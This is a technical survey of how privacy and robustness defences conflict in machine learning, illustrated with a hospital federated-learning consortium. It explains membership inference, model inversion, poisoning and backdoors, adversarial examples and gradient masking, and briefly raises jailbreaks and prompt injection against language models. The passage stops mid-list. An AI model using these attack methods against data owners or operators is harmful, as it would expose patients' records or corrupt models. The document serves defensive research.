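# Why software protections for privacy and robustness conflict in AI systems, and when hardware can replace them

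## What privacy and robustness mean for an AI system, and what protects each

Privacy means limits on what anyone can learn about the people or records behind an AI system's training data or inputs. Robustness means that the system keeps working correctly when someone manipulates its inputs, its training data or its users' contributions. Most defences for either goal are software protections, which are algorithms that add noise, encrypt or filter data, or change how the system trains. Some of these defences interfere with each other. A hardware protection, which the processor enforces, can sometimes replace one of them.

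Suppose a group of hospitals wants a program to read children's chest X-rays. The program is a model, a large set of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts until the model's answers fit the examples. No hospital has enough X-rays of its own, and law and ethics restrict what it may share. The usual solution is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only a model update, the change in the parameters, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends the result back, and the process repeats. Ziller, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis*, built software for this, called PriMIA, and tried it on three computers with a public set of X-rays. On two test sets from routine hospital care, 497 images in all, the jointly trained model sorted 88 to 89% correctly into normal, bacterial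 pneumonia and viral pneumonia. A model trained on all the images in one place sorted 90 to 91% correctly. The difference was not statistically significant on the one set where they tested it, and two radiologists sorted 79% of that set correctly.

Consortia like this exist outside the laboratory. *衛福部啟動跨國聯邦學習平台 強化智慧醫療效能*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes a national platform that links 16 hospitals and uses the health ministry's server to combine their updates. The ministry's head of information explained that records stay in the hospital and only trained parameters leave it. These updates still carry information about the records, so he was too hopeful in concluding that the data cannot leak.

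### Who threatens the consortium

The server operator is the most obvious threat to privacy. Researchers usually model this operator as an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A trusted server, by contrast, is one that the participants allow to see their unprotected data. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) measured what a curious server could learn from four hospital centres that jointly trained a model to turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Their simulated server took a candidate scan, computed the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters, and compared this with each centre's update. A close match suggested that the centre had trained on the scan.

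The attack's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker already held the original scans, so these figures are an upper limit. When the same team tried to reconstruct scans from the updates, they recovered only a coarse outline of the anatomy.

Other hospitals can also try to extract private data from the shared model, since each of them receives it in every round. So can people who only query the finished model. A doctor who sends a scan to a hosted model faces a different privacy risk, because the model's operator normally sees the scan.

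Two attacks on privacy recur throughout the research:

- **Membership inference** works out whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version exploits the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on, so the attacker sets a threshold and counts every record with a smaller error as a member. If the training data came from a pneumonia ward, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
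- **Model inversion** reconstructs representative training data, such as a face or a typical scan, from a model. The attacker starts from a blank or random image and changes it step by step until the model's response, or the gradient the image would produce, matches what the attacker has observed.

An attacker can undermine robustness with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong, such as an X-ray with invisible changes that the model misclassifies as normal. Another attack is poisoning, which means corrupting training data or submitted model updates. Poisoning can damage the model in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small mark in the corner of an image that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. A malicious hospital, or one with a compromised computer, is well placed to poison the model because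 it controls both its data and its updates.

Misuse by users matters less for a scan classifier, which can only return one of three labels. It would matter if the consortium added a chat assistant to draft reports, since a user could word a request to get content that the operator forbids. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), accordingly lists misuse only for generative systems. It separates misuse from privacy compromises, integrity violations (wrong outputs) and availability violations (a system that stops being usable). These classes sort attacks by the attacker's goal, and one technique can serve several goals. In generative systems, for example, backdoor poisoning appears under both integrity and privacy.

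### Differential privacy, and one step of DP-SGD

Blocking the attacks known today gives no assurance about tomorrow's. Differential privacy is a guarantee that does not depend on the attack. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and whichever of the two datasets comes first,

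Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small slack δ. A smaller ε sets a stricter limit. Suppose a study's published model has a 1% chance of leading an insurer to raise a patient's premium if she stays out of the study. If she takes part, ε = 1 limits that chance to about 2.7%, ignoring δ, and ε = 3 limits it to about 20%. With ε = 10 the factor exceeds 22,000, so the inequality alone rules out almost nothing. Hospital consortia work with an ε of about 1 to 3, according to *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023).

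The guarantee protects individuals but does not hide facts about the population. If the model shows that a certain shadow usually means bacterial pneumonia, this holds for the patient whether or not she took part, so learning it does not breach her privacy. The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one record. A patient with five X-rays in the dataset gets weaker protection if each image counts as a record than if all five count as one.

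Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to train with this guarantee. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes one step of DP-SGD as follows.

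1. Clip. The program draws a batch of B records, computes each record's gradient gᵢ separately, and shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
2. Add noise. The program sums the clipped gradients and adds to each parameter's total a random number from a bell curve with spread σC, where σ is the noise level.
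3. Average and move. The program divides by B and shifts the parameters θ a small distance λ against the result.

As a formula, with ξ for the random draw:

θ_new = θ − (λ/B) · [ Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ ],  where clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Clipping makes the noise sufficient because it limits how far one X-ray can shift the sum to at most C, and the noise has a spread of σ times C. Without this limit, a very unusual X-ray could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would cover its effect. Each training step reveals a little more about the X-rays, so ε grows during training. Once the model is released, however, nothing computed from it can weaken the guarantee.

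Who adds the noise depends on whom the hospitals trust. If they trust the server, it can add noise once, to the combined result. If they trust nobody, each hospital must add noise before sending anything, which adds up to far more noise overall. NIST describes a compromise in which intermediaries called shufflers batch the contributions and add some noise of their own, so the total falls between these two amounts. This works as long as the shufflers don't collude with whoever collects the data.

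### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it resists them. It alternates between two steps. First, the program takes an X-ray x with its correct label y and, keeping the model's parameters fixed, searches for the image x′ within a distance r of x that raises the model's error L the most. Then it keeps x′ fixed and changes the parameters to lower the error on it, still using y as the correct label.

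x′ = the image within distance r of x for which L(θ; x′, y) is largest

θ_new = θ − (λ/B) · Σᵢ ∇L(θ; x′ᵢ, yᵢ)

∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the parameters. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) write the same idea as a nested problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the greatest error an attacker could cause. Nobody can compute that greatest error exactly for a large neural network, so the program approximates it by taking a few steps from the original image in directions that increase the error. The resulting model resists alterations of roughly the size and type used in training, but a better search may still find one that causes an error.

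The training steps in DP-SGD and adversarial training have almost the same form. Each takes a batch, computes a gradient for every record and averages the gradients. But they treat a single record in opposite ways, because DP-SGD caps its influence while adversarial training has the model fit a whole neighbourhood around it.

### Protections for joint training and remote use

**Secure aggregation** is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of participants' updates but not any single update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each altered update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. When Raggio and colleagues used secure aggregation, their membership attack's score fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, with no loss of image quality. They call this near-random, which is accurate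 for three of the four centres. At the fourth, the attack scored 0.23, so an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77, though that score may be chance because the centre had only 15 patients.

**Robust aggregation** combines updates using a rule that limits the effect of malicious ones. If four hospitals propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for a parameter, the mean is 25.75 and the median is 1.05. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1.05. In the same MRI experiment, one centre trained on pure noise. Under plain averaging, the error at one of the honest centres rose from 119 to 842 Hounsfield units, the brightness scale of CT images. With the median, it was 118. The median helped less reliably when the poisoned scans contained only 10% noise, probably because honest hospitals' scanners differ by about as much. Secure aggregation and the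 median each countered the attack they were meant for, but the team did not test them together.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, and only the owner of the key can read the result. It takes more time and memory than computing on unencrypted data. d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba (2024), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, considered it realistic for predictions from smaller models when users can tolerate a delay.

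**Secure multi-party computation** splits each input into random-looking shares and distributes them among several parties, who compute on the shares and reconstruct only the final result. PriMIA uses it for remote diagnosis, so the hospital doesn't see the model, the model's owner doesn't see the scan, and only the hospital can read the result.

An **enclave**, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine whose memory the processor shields from the operating system and the operator. It can prove to a remote user which program it is running by providing a signed statement, called a remote attestation.

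### Hiding the computation or limiting the output

Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and enclaves all hide data while a machine processes it. Differential privacy limits what the output reveals about that data. The rest of this report's discussion of conflicts and substitutes depends on this distinction.

Strobel and Shokri distinguish direct leakage, where an untrusted party gets the data itself, from indirect leakage, where someone who sees only the model infers things about the data. Suppose the consortium encrypts every update and trains inside a flawless enclave. The trained model is the same as it would have been without these protections, so if it makes smaller errors on the X-rays it trained on, someone with access to those errors can still run membership inference. The drop that secure aggregation produced in the MRI experiment concerns the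 server's view of individual updates and does not establish any protection against strangers who query the finished model. Conversely, DP-SGD limits indirect leakage but does not prevent direct leakage, since a server that runs it on pooled scans can publish a private model while its operator reads every scan.

A hospital group that distrusts both the server and the public therefore needs both kinds of protection. PriMIA's 2020 design, for example, relied on secure aggregation and encrypted prediction, and *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the framework as differentially private as well.

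Hiding a computation doesn't make its result correct. An adversarial example still produces a wrong output when it is encrypted, and an enclave will train a model on poisoned data just as it would on clean data.

### How to measure each goal

Privacy has two measures. The first, ε, sets an upper bound on the leak. No attack can reveal more than the inequality allows, and real attacks often reveal much less. Two values of ε are comparable only if they share the same δ, the same definition of one record, and the same party adding the noise. The second measure, attack success, sets a lower bound by showing what at least one attacker can achieve. A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy. Ziller and colleagues could recover nothing usable from their model with one inversion method, but a stronger method might have succeeded.

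An attack's average accuracy can also hide the harm it does to a few people. Suppose 1,000 patients were in the training data ("members") and 1,000 were not. An attack that identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else is right 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance, even though it has exposed ten people. A better measure is the share of members the attack finds at a low false-alarm rate, such as when it wrongly flags at most one non-member in a thousand. By that measure, this attack finds at least 1% of members, ten times what guessing would.

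Evaluators usually measure robustness against altered inputs as accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered by up to a stated size. Like attack success, this measure reflects only the attacks that someone tried. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof that no alteration below a stated size can change a given prediction. Evaluators report the share of test inputs that have both such a proof and a correct answer.

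In joint training, robustness is measured by the share of malicious participants the system tolerates before its accuracy collapses. Without a good defence, that share can be small. Allouah and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 10% of hospitals pushed a pneumonia classifier from 85% accuracy to below chance. Taking the median of participants' updates can in principle withstand any malicious minority, but only if the honest updates resemble one another. In a consortium of four hospitals, a single malicious one is already 25% of the participants, and some robust rules, such as Krum, need more than four participants to work.

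## How training for privacy can make a model easier to fool

DP-SGD limits what a model reveals about any one training record. It also changes the model's decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that receive different labels. If a boundary lies close to an X-ray, a small alteration to the image can change its predicted label. Since 2020, researchers have found that private training often moves these boundaries closer to the data. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the developer sets the clipping and the noise, and some apparent exceptions probably appeared only because the attack used to test the model failed.

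### How clipping and noise move the borders

A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Suppose it correctly labels an X-ray as normal. The distance from that X-ray to the border with another label is roughly

distance ≈ lead / steepness

The lead is the gap between the two scores. The steepness is how fast that gap can change as the pixels change, measured by the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. With a lead of 2 and a steepness of 1, the border is at a distance of 2. If the steepness rises to 4 and the lead on the unaltered X-ray stays the same, the distance falls to 0.5.

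Records that the model gets wrong, or only just right, usually produce the longest gradients, so in ordinary training they push the model's decision boundary away hardest. Clipping shortens these gradients and so weakens the push. The boundary can then settle closer to unusual X-rays, where a smaller change to the image is enough to fool the model. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses a small network mathematically and also concludes that clipping does the most harm to groups of records with long gradients.

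Noise mainly affects the steepness. Take a single neuron that multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the noise has left a random +0.01 or −0.01 in every weight. An attacker who knows the weights and may change each pixel by 0.1 can match every change to the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by only about √784 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03. So the leftover noise can do little harm on ordinary images and still help an attacker a lot. The attacker's shift is about 28 times the random one here, and would be about 224 times as large for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

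This leftover noise builds up during training because the sum of T independent random draws has a spread √T times that of a single draw. Later gradients correct some of the noise, but only where it raises the error on the training data.

Clipping can also make a model harder to fool. It limits how far the data can move the parameters in one step, which tends to keep the weights small, so the scores change less when the input changes. Knowing how clipping works is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular private model is easier to fool.

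### Early tests on handwritten digits

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network twice on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They used ordinary training once and DP-SGD once, with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, for an ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The ordinary network classified 99.1% of unaltered test images correctly, and the private one 96.5%.

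The team then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search also used in adversarial training. When PGD could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one. The gap between them grew from 2.6 points to almost 20. When PGD could change each pixel by up to three tenths of the range, both networks were right at most 1% of the time, so the comparison was no longer informative.

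Consistent with this result, the average distance from a test image to the nearest border was about 15% shorter in the private network. Its borders also curved more sharply, with a largest curvature value about 100 times higher. A sharply curved border can come close to an image in a few directions even if it is far away in most.

The private network was also less accurate on images with corruptions that weren't designed to fool it. Across 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur, rotation and fog, the ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. When brightness changed, the ordinary network still scored 96.7%, but the private one fell to 27.6%. A hospital consortium should worry about this as much as about attackers, since scanners differ in brightness and contrast.

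On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the private network was 70.1% accurate before any attack, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary one. Tursynbek and colleagues considered this gap too wide to compare the networks' accuracy under attack fairly. They instead measured the distance from the images to each network's decision borders, and found that the private network's borders were about 11% closer on average.

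In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the MNIST comparison with two small networks and a wider range of attacks. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, 1,000 per test, so that the private models' lower starting accuracy could not distort the results. One of their attacks, the boundary attack, uses only the network's final labels. It starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong.

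The table shows how often this attack produced an adversarial example. Size here means the straight-line distance between the altered and original images across all pixels, so it is not comparable with the per-pixel limits above.

| Training | LeNet, size 1 | LeNet, size 2 | Second network, size 1 | Second network, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
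| σ = 3, C = 1 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

Boenisch and colleagues report σ and C but not ε. Their training run at σ = 1.3 was as long as the 2020 experiment's and used nearly the same batch size, so its ε was probably similar.

The rows with C = 10 show a large loss of robustness without a stricter privacy guarantee. The noise grows in proportion to C, so for a given σ, batch size and number of steps, ε is the same whether C is 1 or 10. On the second network, raising C from 1 to 10 at σ = 1.3 quadrupled the attack's success at size 1. The team also kept the learning rate (the λ in the DP-SGD formula) fixed, so each step at C = 10 added ten times as much noise to the parameters as at C = 1. Lowering the learning rate to compensate might have made the loss of robustness much smaller.

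At C = 1 the results were mixed. The private networks were easier to fool than the ordinary ones with alterations of size 1, but somewhat harder with alterations of size 2. Another attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that works, fooled the private LeNet with a smaller alteration than the ordinary LeNet (1.06 against 1.21), but required a larger one for the private version of the second network than for the ordinary version (1.37 against 1.20).

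The same experiments help separate the effects of clipping and noise. When the team clipped to C = 1 and added no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, the boundary attack fooled LeNet on 38.0% of images at size 1. The rate was almost the same with noise, so clipping caused nearly all of the damage in that case. On the second network, clipping alone made hardly any difference at size 1. With C = 10, noise caused most of the damage on both networks.

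### When a weak attack makes a private model look strong

Tursynbek and colleagues had also found settings in which privacy seemed to improve robustness. When they raised C, which also raised the noise, the private network's accuracy under strong attack levelled off instead of continuing to fall. At still higher values of C, it levelled off at a higher accuracy. They concluded that privacy and robustness need not conflict and can support each other.

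The later experiments suggest another explanation, called gradient masking. PGD uses the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. If the gradient is zero, or so large and erratic that it gives no useful direction, PGD fails to find an adversarial example even when one is nearby. The model then appears robust to PGD, but other attacks still fool it.

In Boenisch and colleagues' second network, at σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, PGD's success rate also levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. But at σ = 2 and C = 10, the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled this network on 98.3% of images with alterations of size 1. PGD stalled because of the private networks' gradients. In one layer, they ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with about −10 to 10 in the ordinary network, and more of them were exactly zero.

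The team then chose settings to produce the effect on purpose. With σ = 2 and C = 5, the second network looked more robust than the ordinary version when tested with the attack that seeks the smallest alteration. That attack needed a change of 1.34 to fool the second network and 1.20 to fool the ordinary one. But the boundary attack at size 1 fooled the second network on 95.3% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary one.

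A robustness figure for a private model therefore means little if it comes from a single gradient-based attack. Some checks can expose the problem. An attack should succeed more often when it gets more steps or a larger permitted alteration, and always when the alteration has no limit. An attack that uses gradients should also succeed more often than one that doesn't. Another check is to create adversarial examples on one model and try them on another. In these experiments they carried over well between models trained with DP-SGD at low values of C, so an attacker without access to a private model could train a similar one and use it to create adversarial examples.

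Both studies used small networks, and the attack results come from images of 28 by 28 pixels. The studies show that DP-SGD can reduce robustness and that careless testing can hide this, but their figures can't be applied to a large medical model.

### What has been proved

Xu and Chen tried to explain the experiments with a theorem. Their network has two layers and sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has two parts, one with a pattern that identifies the class and one with random noise. For this setting they derived a limit on the adversarial loss, which is the average error when an attacker makes the worst alteration up to size r:

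adversarial loss ≤ limit on ordinary loss + O( [ TC/m + √(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀ ] · r · d^(1−1/p) )

T is the number of training steps, m the number of neurons per class, d the length of each part of the input, σₙ the spread of the privacy noise and σ₀ the spread of the random starting parameters. p sets how the alteration is measured (p = 2 for straight-line distance, p = ∞ for the largest change to any one entry). O(…) means "at most some constant times". Like the accumulated noise in the single neuron above, the middle term grows with √T and σₙ. For a fixed ε, more steps also require more noise per step, so the term grows faster than √T. The first term shrinks as C gets smaller, which is consistent with the restraining effect of clipping.

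The theorem gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and this bound rises with the noise. The actual loss could stay flat even as the bound rises, so the theorem doesn't prove that privacy noise makes a network easier to attack.

The same analysis gives a lower bound on the expected loss on ordinary inputs, and this bound also rises with the noise. It applies to adversarial loss as well, since an attacker can always leave an input unaltered. But it shows only that noise makes the network worse in general. The conflict is about whether noise widens the gap between the loss on ordinary inputs and the loss on altered ones, and the bound leaves that open.

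Their experiments don't close this gap because they include no network trained without DP-SGD for comparison. The researchers trained networks with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and shrank the object in each image by adding a border around it. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 95% without a border to 1% when the border made up 75% of the image, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 97% to 86%. The smaller digits may explain some of the drop under attack, so the results don't show how much DP-SGD contributed.

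*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, by Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, proves a firmer result for a simpler kind of model, a classifier that divides the input space with a single flat border, like a straight line drawn across a page. The paper bounds the number of training examples needed to learn such a border when the method must be both differentially private and robust to alterations up to a given size, measured by straight-line distance. Over a wide range of conditions, the number proven sufficient is close to the number proven necessary. Learning with both properties is harder than learning with either alone.

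In this setting, no algorithm can achieve both privacy and robustness without additional data, but a consortium with enough records can have both. The team also built an algorithm that achieves both and tested it on handwritten digits. It remains unknown how much more data a deep network, with its curved borders, would need.

### Defences against model inversion show a similar pattern

Developers have also built training methods specifically to defend against model inversion. Many of these try to reduce how much the network's internal values depend on its input images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) argue in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that three such defences work in a different way, which makes the models easier to fool.

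Their explanation depends on non-robust features. These are patterns in an image that help to predict its label, but people can't see them and tiny alterations can erase or fake them. A face recogniser might use the shape of a nose, which is visible and stable, or a faint texture that happens to differ between people. A model inversion attacker searches for an image that the model confidently assigns to the target person. That image looks like the person if the model relies on visible features, but may be unrecognisable if it relies on faint textures.

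To test this, the team trained face recognisers on two public photo collections with and without the defences. Their attacker reconstructed faces using the model's parameters and a program that generates realistic faces, and a separate classifier judged whether each reconstruction showed the right person. On one collection, 88.2% of reconstructions from an undefended network succeeded, compared with 19.0% from a network protected by TL-DMI, a defence that trains only part of the network on the private photos. Accuracy at recognising faces fell only from 95.8% to 91.1%.

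The team then attacked the same models with adversarial examples. Such tests usually let each pixel change by up to 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At this limit no model kept more than 0.4% accuracy, with or without a defence, because none had undergone adversarial training. The team therefore had to use much smaller changes to compare the models. At a limit of 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, the undefended network was still right 89.9% of the time, while the one with TL-DMI was never right.

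They went on to fit a regression to 18 models, including undefended ones. It predicted the success of model inversion from a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under alterations of three sizes:

leakage = b₀ + b₁·(ordinary accuracy) + b₂·(accuracy at 0.0025) + b₃·(accuracy at 0.0005) + b₄·(accuracy at 0.00001)

Models that were more resistant to alterations leaked more. The fit was close, with an R² of about 0.93 to 0.95 depending on the type of regression (1 is a perfect fit).

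This result calls for some caution because the regression has five coefficients for only 18 models, so it could fit well even if the relationship were weak. The smallest alteration barely changes the image, so accuracy at that size is almost the same as ordinary accuracy, and the regression can't cleanly separate the two. On the second photo collection, one defence broke the pattern by reducing leakage and raising accuracy at 0.0025, though it lowered accuracy at the two smaller sizes. Saving the image in an ordinary format would also erase an alteration of an eighth of a brightness step, so these tests are better evidence about which features the models use than about a practical attack.

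The team's causal test is more persuasive. It used a new training method that does the reverse of adversarial training. The method alters a photo of one person until the model identifies it as someone else, then trains the model to give the altered photo that wrong name. This teaches the model to rely on the faint patterns in the alteration. The team trained ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to this method, which cut the success rate of model inversion from 84% to 6.5%. Making a model rely on non-robust features can therefore protect faces, but it directly reduces robustness. Other defences may work differently, and the tests did not include DP-SGD.

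In July, four other defences, which obstruct the gradients that the inversion attack follows, did not fit the pattern. In October the same group returned to this type of defence in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They suspected that these defences were a privacy version of gradient masking, blocking one particular attack without removing the information it targets. They changed the attack's measure of error and made its steps ten times larger. On one collection, its success rate then rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, Trap-MID. The Trap-MID result was higher than the unmodified attack achieved against an undefended network.

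They also rescored the reconstructed faces with a second judge, a classifier whose adversarial training made it rely more on visible features. Then they fitted the July regression to the original three defences and the undefended models, and used it to predict the leakage of models that were not in the fitting data. The fit on these new models was 0.598 with the standard attack and judge. When both the attack and the judge were changed, the fit rose to 0.740 and the typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points.

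This makes a broader pattern more likely, but an error of 16 points leaves room for exceptions. The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. For one adversarially trained model, the second judge recognised 90.1% of the reconstructed faces and the first only 43.0%. For an undefended model, the first judge recognised 82.3% and the second 46.3%. A judge may do best on faces from models that resemble it, which could improve the fit for reasons unrelated to privacy. Smith and colleagues therefore treat neither judge as the truth. Both studies come from the same group and cover only image classifiers.

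### Noise can also make predictions more stable

The noise in DP-SGD enters the parameters during training, whereas noise added to an input at prediction time can give certified robustness. PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the mathematics of differential privacy to the input image. It compares two images that differ by a small alteration, rather than two datasets that differ by one record. Tursynbek and colleagues describe the method as adding random noise to the input and guaranteeing that the predicted label holds throughout a surrounding region.

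The guarantee follows from the inequality for differential privacy. Suppose that with random noise a model labels an X-ray as normal with probability 0.9 and as pneumonia with probability 0.1, and that the noise gives ε = 1 for alterations up to some size (ignoring δ). After any such alteration, the probability of "normal" is at least 0.9/e ≈ 0.33 and that of "pneumonia" is at most 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so "normal" is still the more likely label. PixelDP therefore uses the tools of privacy to make a model robust, but it does not make the model private in the sense used here, because the guarantee does not cover the people in the training data.

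DP-CERT, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tries to provide both privacy and certified robustness. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining DP-SGD with training on noisy copies of the images, so that the model's robustness can be certified. The copies are necessary because certification relies on a vote over noisy inputs, which works only if the model classifies such inputs well. They don't weaken the privacy guarantee if the program averages the gradients of all copies of a record before clipping, which keeps the record's total influence within the clipping limit C. According to Xu and Chen, Wu and colleagues also found that DP-SGD makes the loss surface less smooth, which is why certificates need special treatment. DP-CERT is thus evidence that DP-SGD harms robustness and that developers can repair the harm.

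Zhang and Bu argued in 2022 that private optimizers can produce robust models. Xu and Chen classify their analysis as one of private linear classifiers, which have flat decision boundaries. It therefore doesn't establish what happens in a deep network, where DP-SGD may also change the boundary's curvature. Still, Zhang and Bu's argument is consistent with the MNIST results at C = 1, where private training made some networks slightly harder to fool.

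Jin and colleagues turn PixelDP's idea around and use certified robustness to protect privacy. Their system makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies all of them and returns the label with the most votes. If the winning label has probability at least p_A under the noise and the runner-up at most p_B, the label can't change within a distance

R = (s/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where s is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 1.28 times s. Every input within that distance gets the same label, so someone who sees only the label can't tell these inputs apart. One parameter thus sets both the robustness and this kind of privacy.

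One model inversion attack uses only a model's output labels, checking how small changes to an image affect them. In tests without the system's protection, it succeeded for 73% of the people it targeted. With moderate noise and 100 copies per query, it succeeded for 21%, and the model's accuracy was still 98.4%. With the strongest noise, it succeeded for 4%, but accuracy fell further.

The team reports that this beats DP-SGD, but their DP-SGD models had an ε of more than three million. An ε that large gives effectively no privacy guarantee, so we can't infer from the comparison how DP-SGD would do at a meaningful ε. The vote limits what a label reveals about the input behind it and withholds clues from an outside attacker. Unlike DP-SGD, it offers no guarantee for individual training records, and an attacker who holds the parameters can skip it. The team also ran the inversion attack at its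 recommended settings, and the October results on model inversion suggest that an attacker who adapts may do better.

### Where the conflict arises

The evidence for a conflict is strongest when a developer trains a network with DP-SGD, adds noise that is large compared with the gradients, and doesn't separately defend against altered inputs. With a low clipping limit, the effect is smaller and sometimes reverses. Since ε doesn't depend on C, the hospital consortium could fix σ to meet its privacy target and then choose C and the learning rate for robustness. It would need to test the result with at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, and with ordinary changes in brightness and contrast. The halfspace theorem suggests that the consortium would also need more X-rays to make the model both private and certifiably robust.

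A second conflict arises when a defence against model inversion makes the model rely on non-robust features. This conflict matters most when attackers hold the model's parameters. In federated learning, every hospital holds them, so a vote over noisy inputs would not stop a curious member from inverting the model. If the consortium instead kept the model on a trusted server that returned only labels, the same vote could make both predictions more stable and inversion harder.

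It is unclear whether any of these findings apply to language models. The experiments above used images, except for one test of the voting system on insurance records. None tested a language model trained with DP-SGD against a jailbreak (a request worded to get content that the operator forbids) or a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Torp and colleagues leave language models to future work.

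The image results may not carry over to assistants. A jailbreak can reword a request completely, so the distance to the nearest border may be the wrong measure. Developers can also start from a model trained on public text and apply DP-SGD only in a final round on private records, which gives the noise fewer steps to build up. A useful test would be to train two copies of the same assistant on the same patient letters, one with DP-SGD and one without, and then try the same jailbreaks and injections on both. The copy without DP-SGD is essential because any further training might weaken an assistant's refusals.

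## How training against altered inputs can expose the training data

Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, makes the model harder to fool. But it often makes membership inference easier, meaning that an attacker can more easily tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The effect depends on the training method, the size of the alterations and the amount of data, and in some settings adversarial training makes membership inference harder.

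### Why a hardened model remembers more

Ordinary training fits a model to each X-ray, while adversarial training also fits it to all the images within distance r of it. This is like adding many extra training images of the same patient. More of the model's decision boundary then depends on that patient, so leaving her out would change the model more than it would under ordinary training.

The resulting stability carries over only partly to patients outside the training data. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal examined a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It correctly classified 96.1% of altered training images but only 46.6% of altered test images. Without alterations, it correctly classified 100% of training images and 87.3% of test images, compared with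 100% and 95.0% for an ordinary network.

An attacker can exploit this gap by altering a photograph and guessing that it is a member of the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. If half of the photographs he tests are members, then by the figures above, he will be right about (96.1 + 53.4)/2 ≈ 75% of the time.

Song and colleagues also measured the influence of single images. They removed ten training images at a time, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on the removed images changed, for 60 images in total. The changes were larger for the hardened network than for the ordinary one.

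### Six defences and two new attacks

This was the first systematic test of whether defences against adversarial examples expose training data. It covered six defences, three of which train on adversarial examples:

- The PGD-based defence trains only on altered images, found with the step-by-step search described earlier.
- The distributional defence penalises large alterations instead of forbidding them.
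- The difference-based defence trains on the original image and adds a penalty if altering it changes the model's output.

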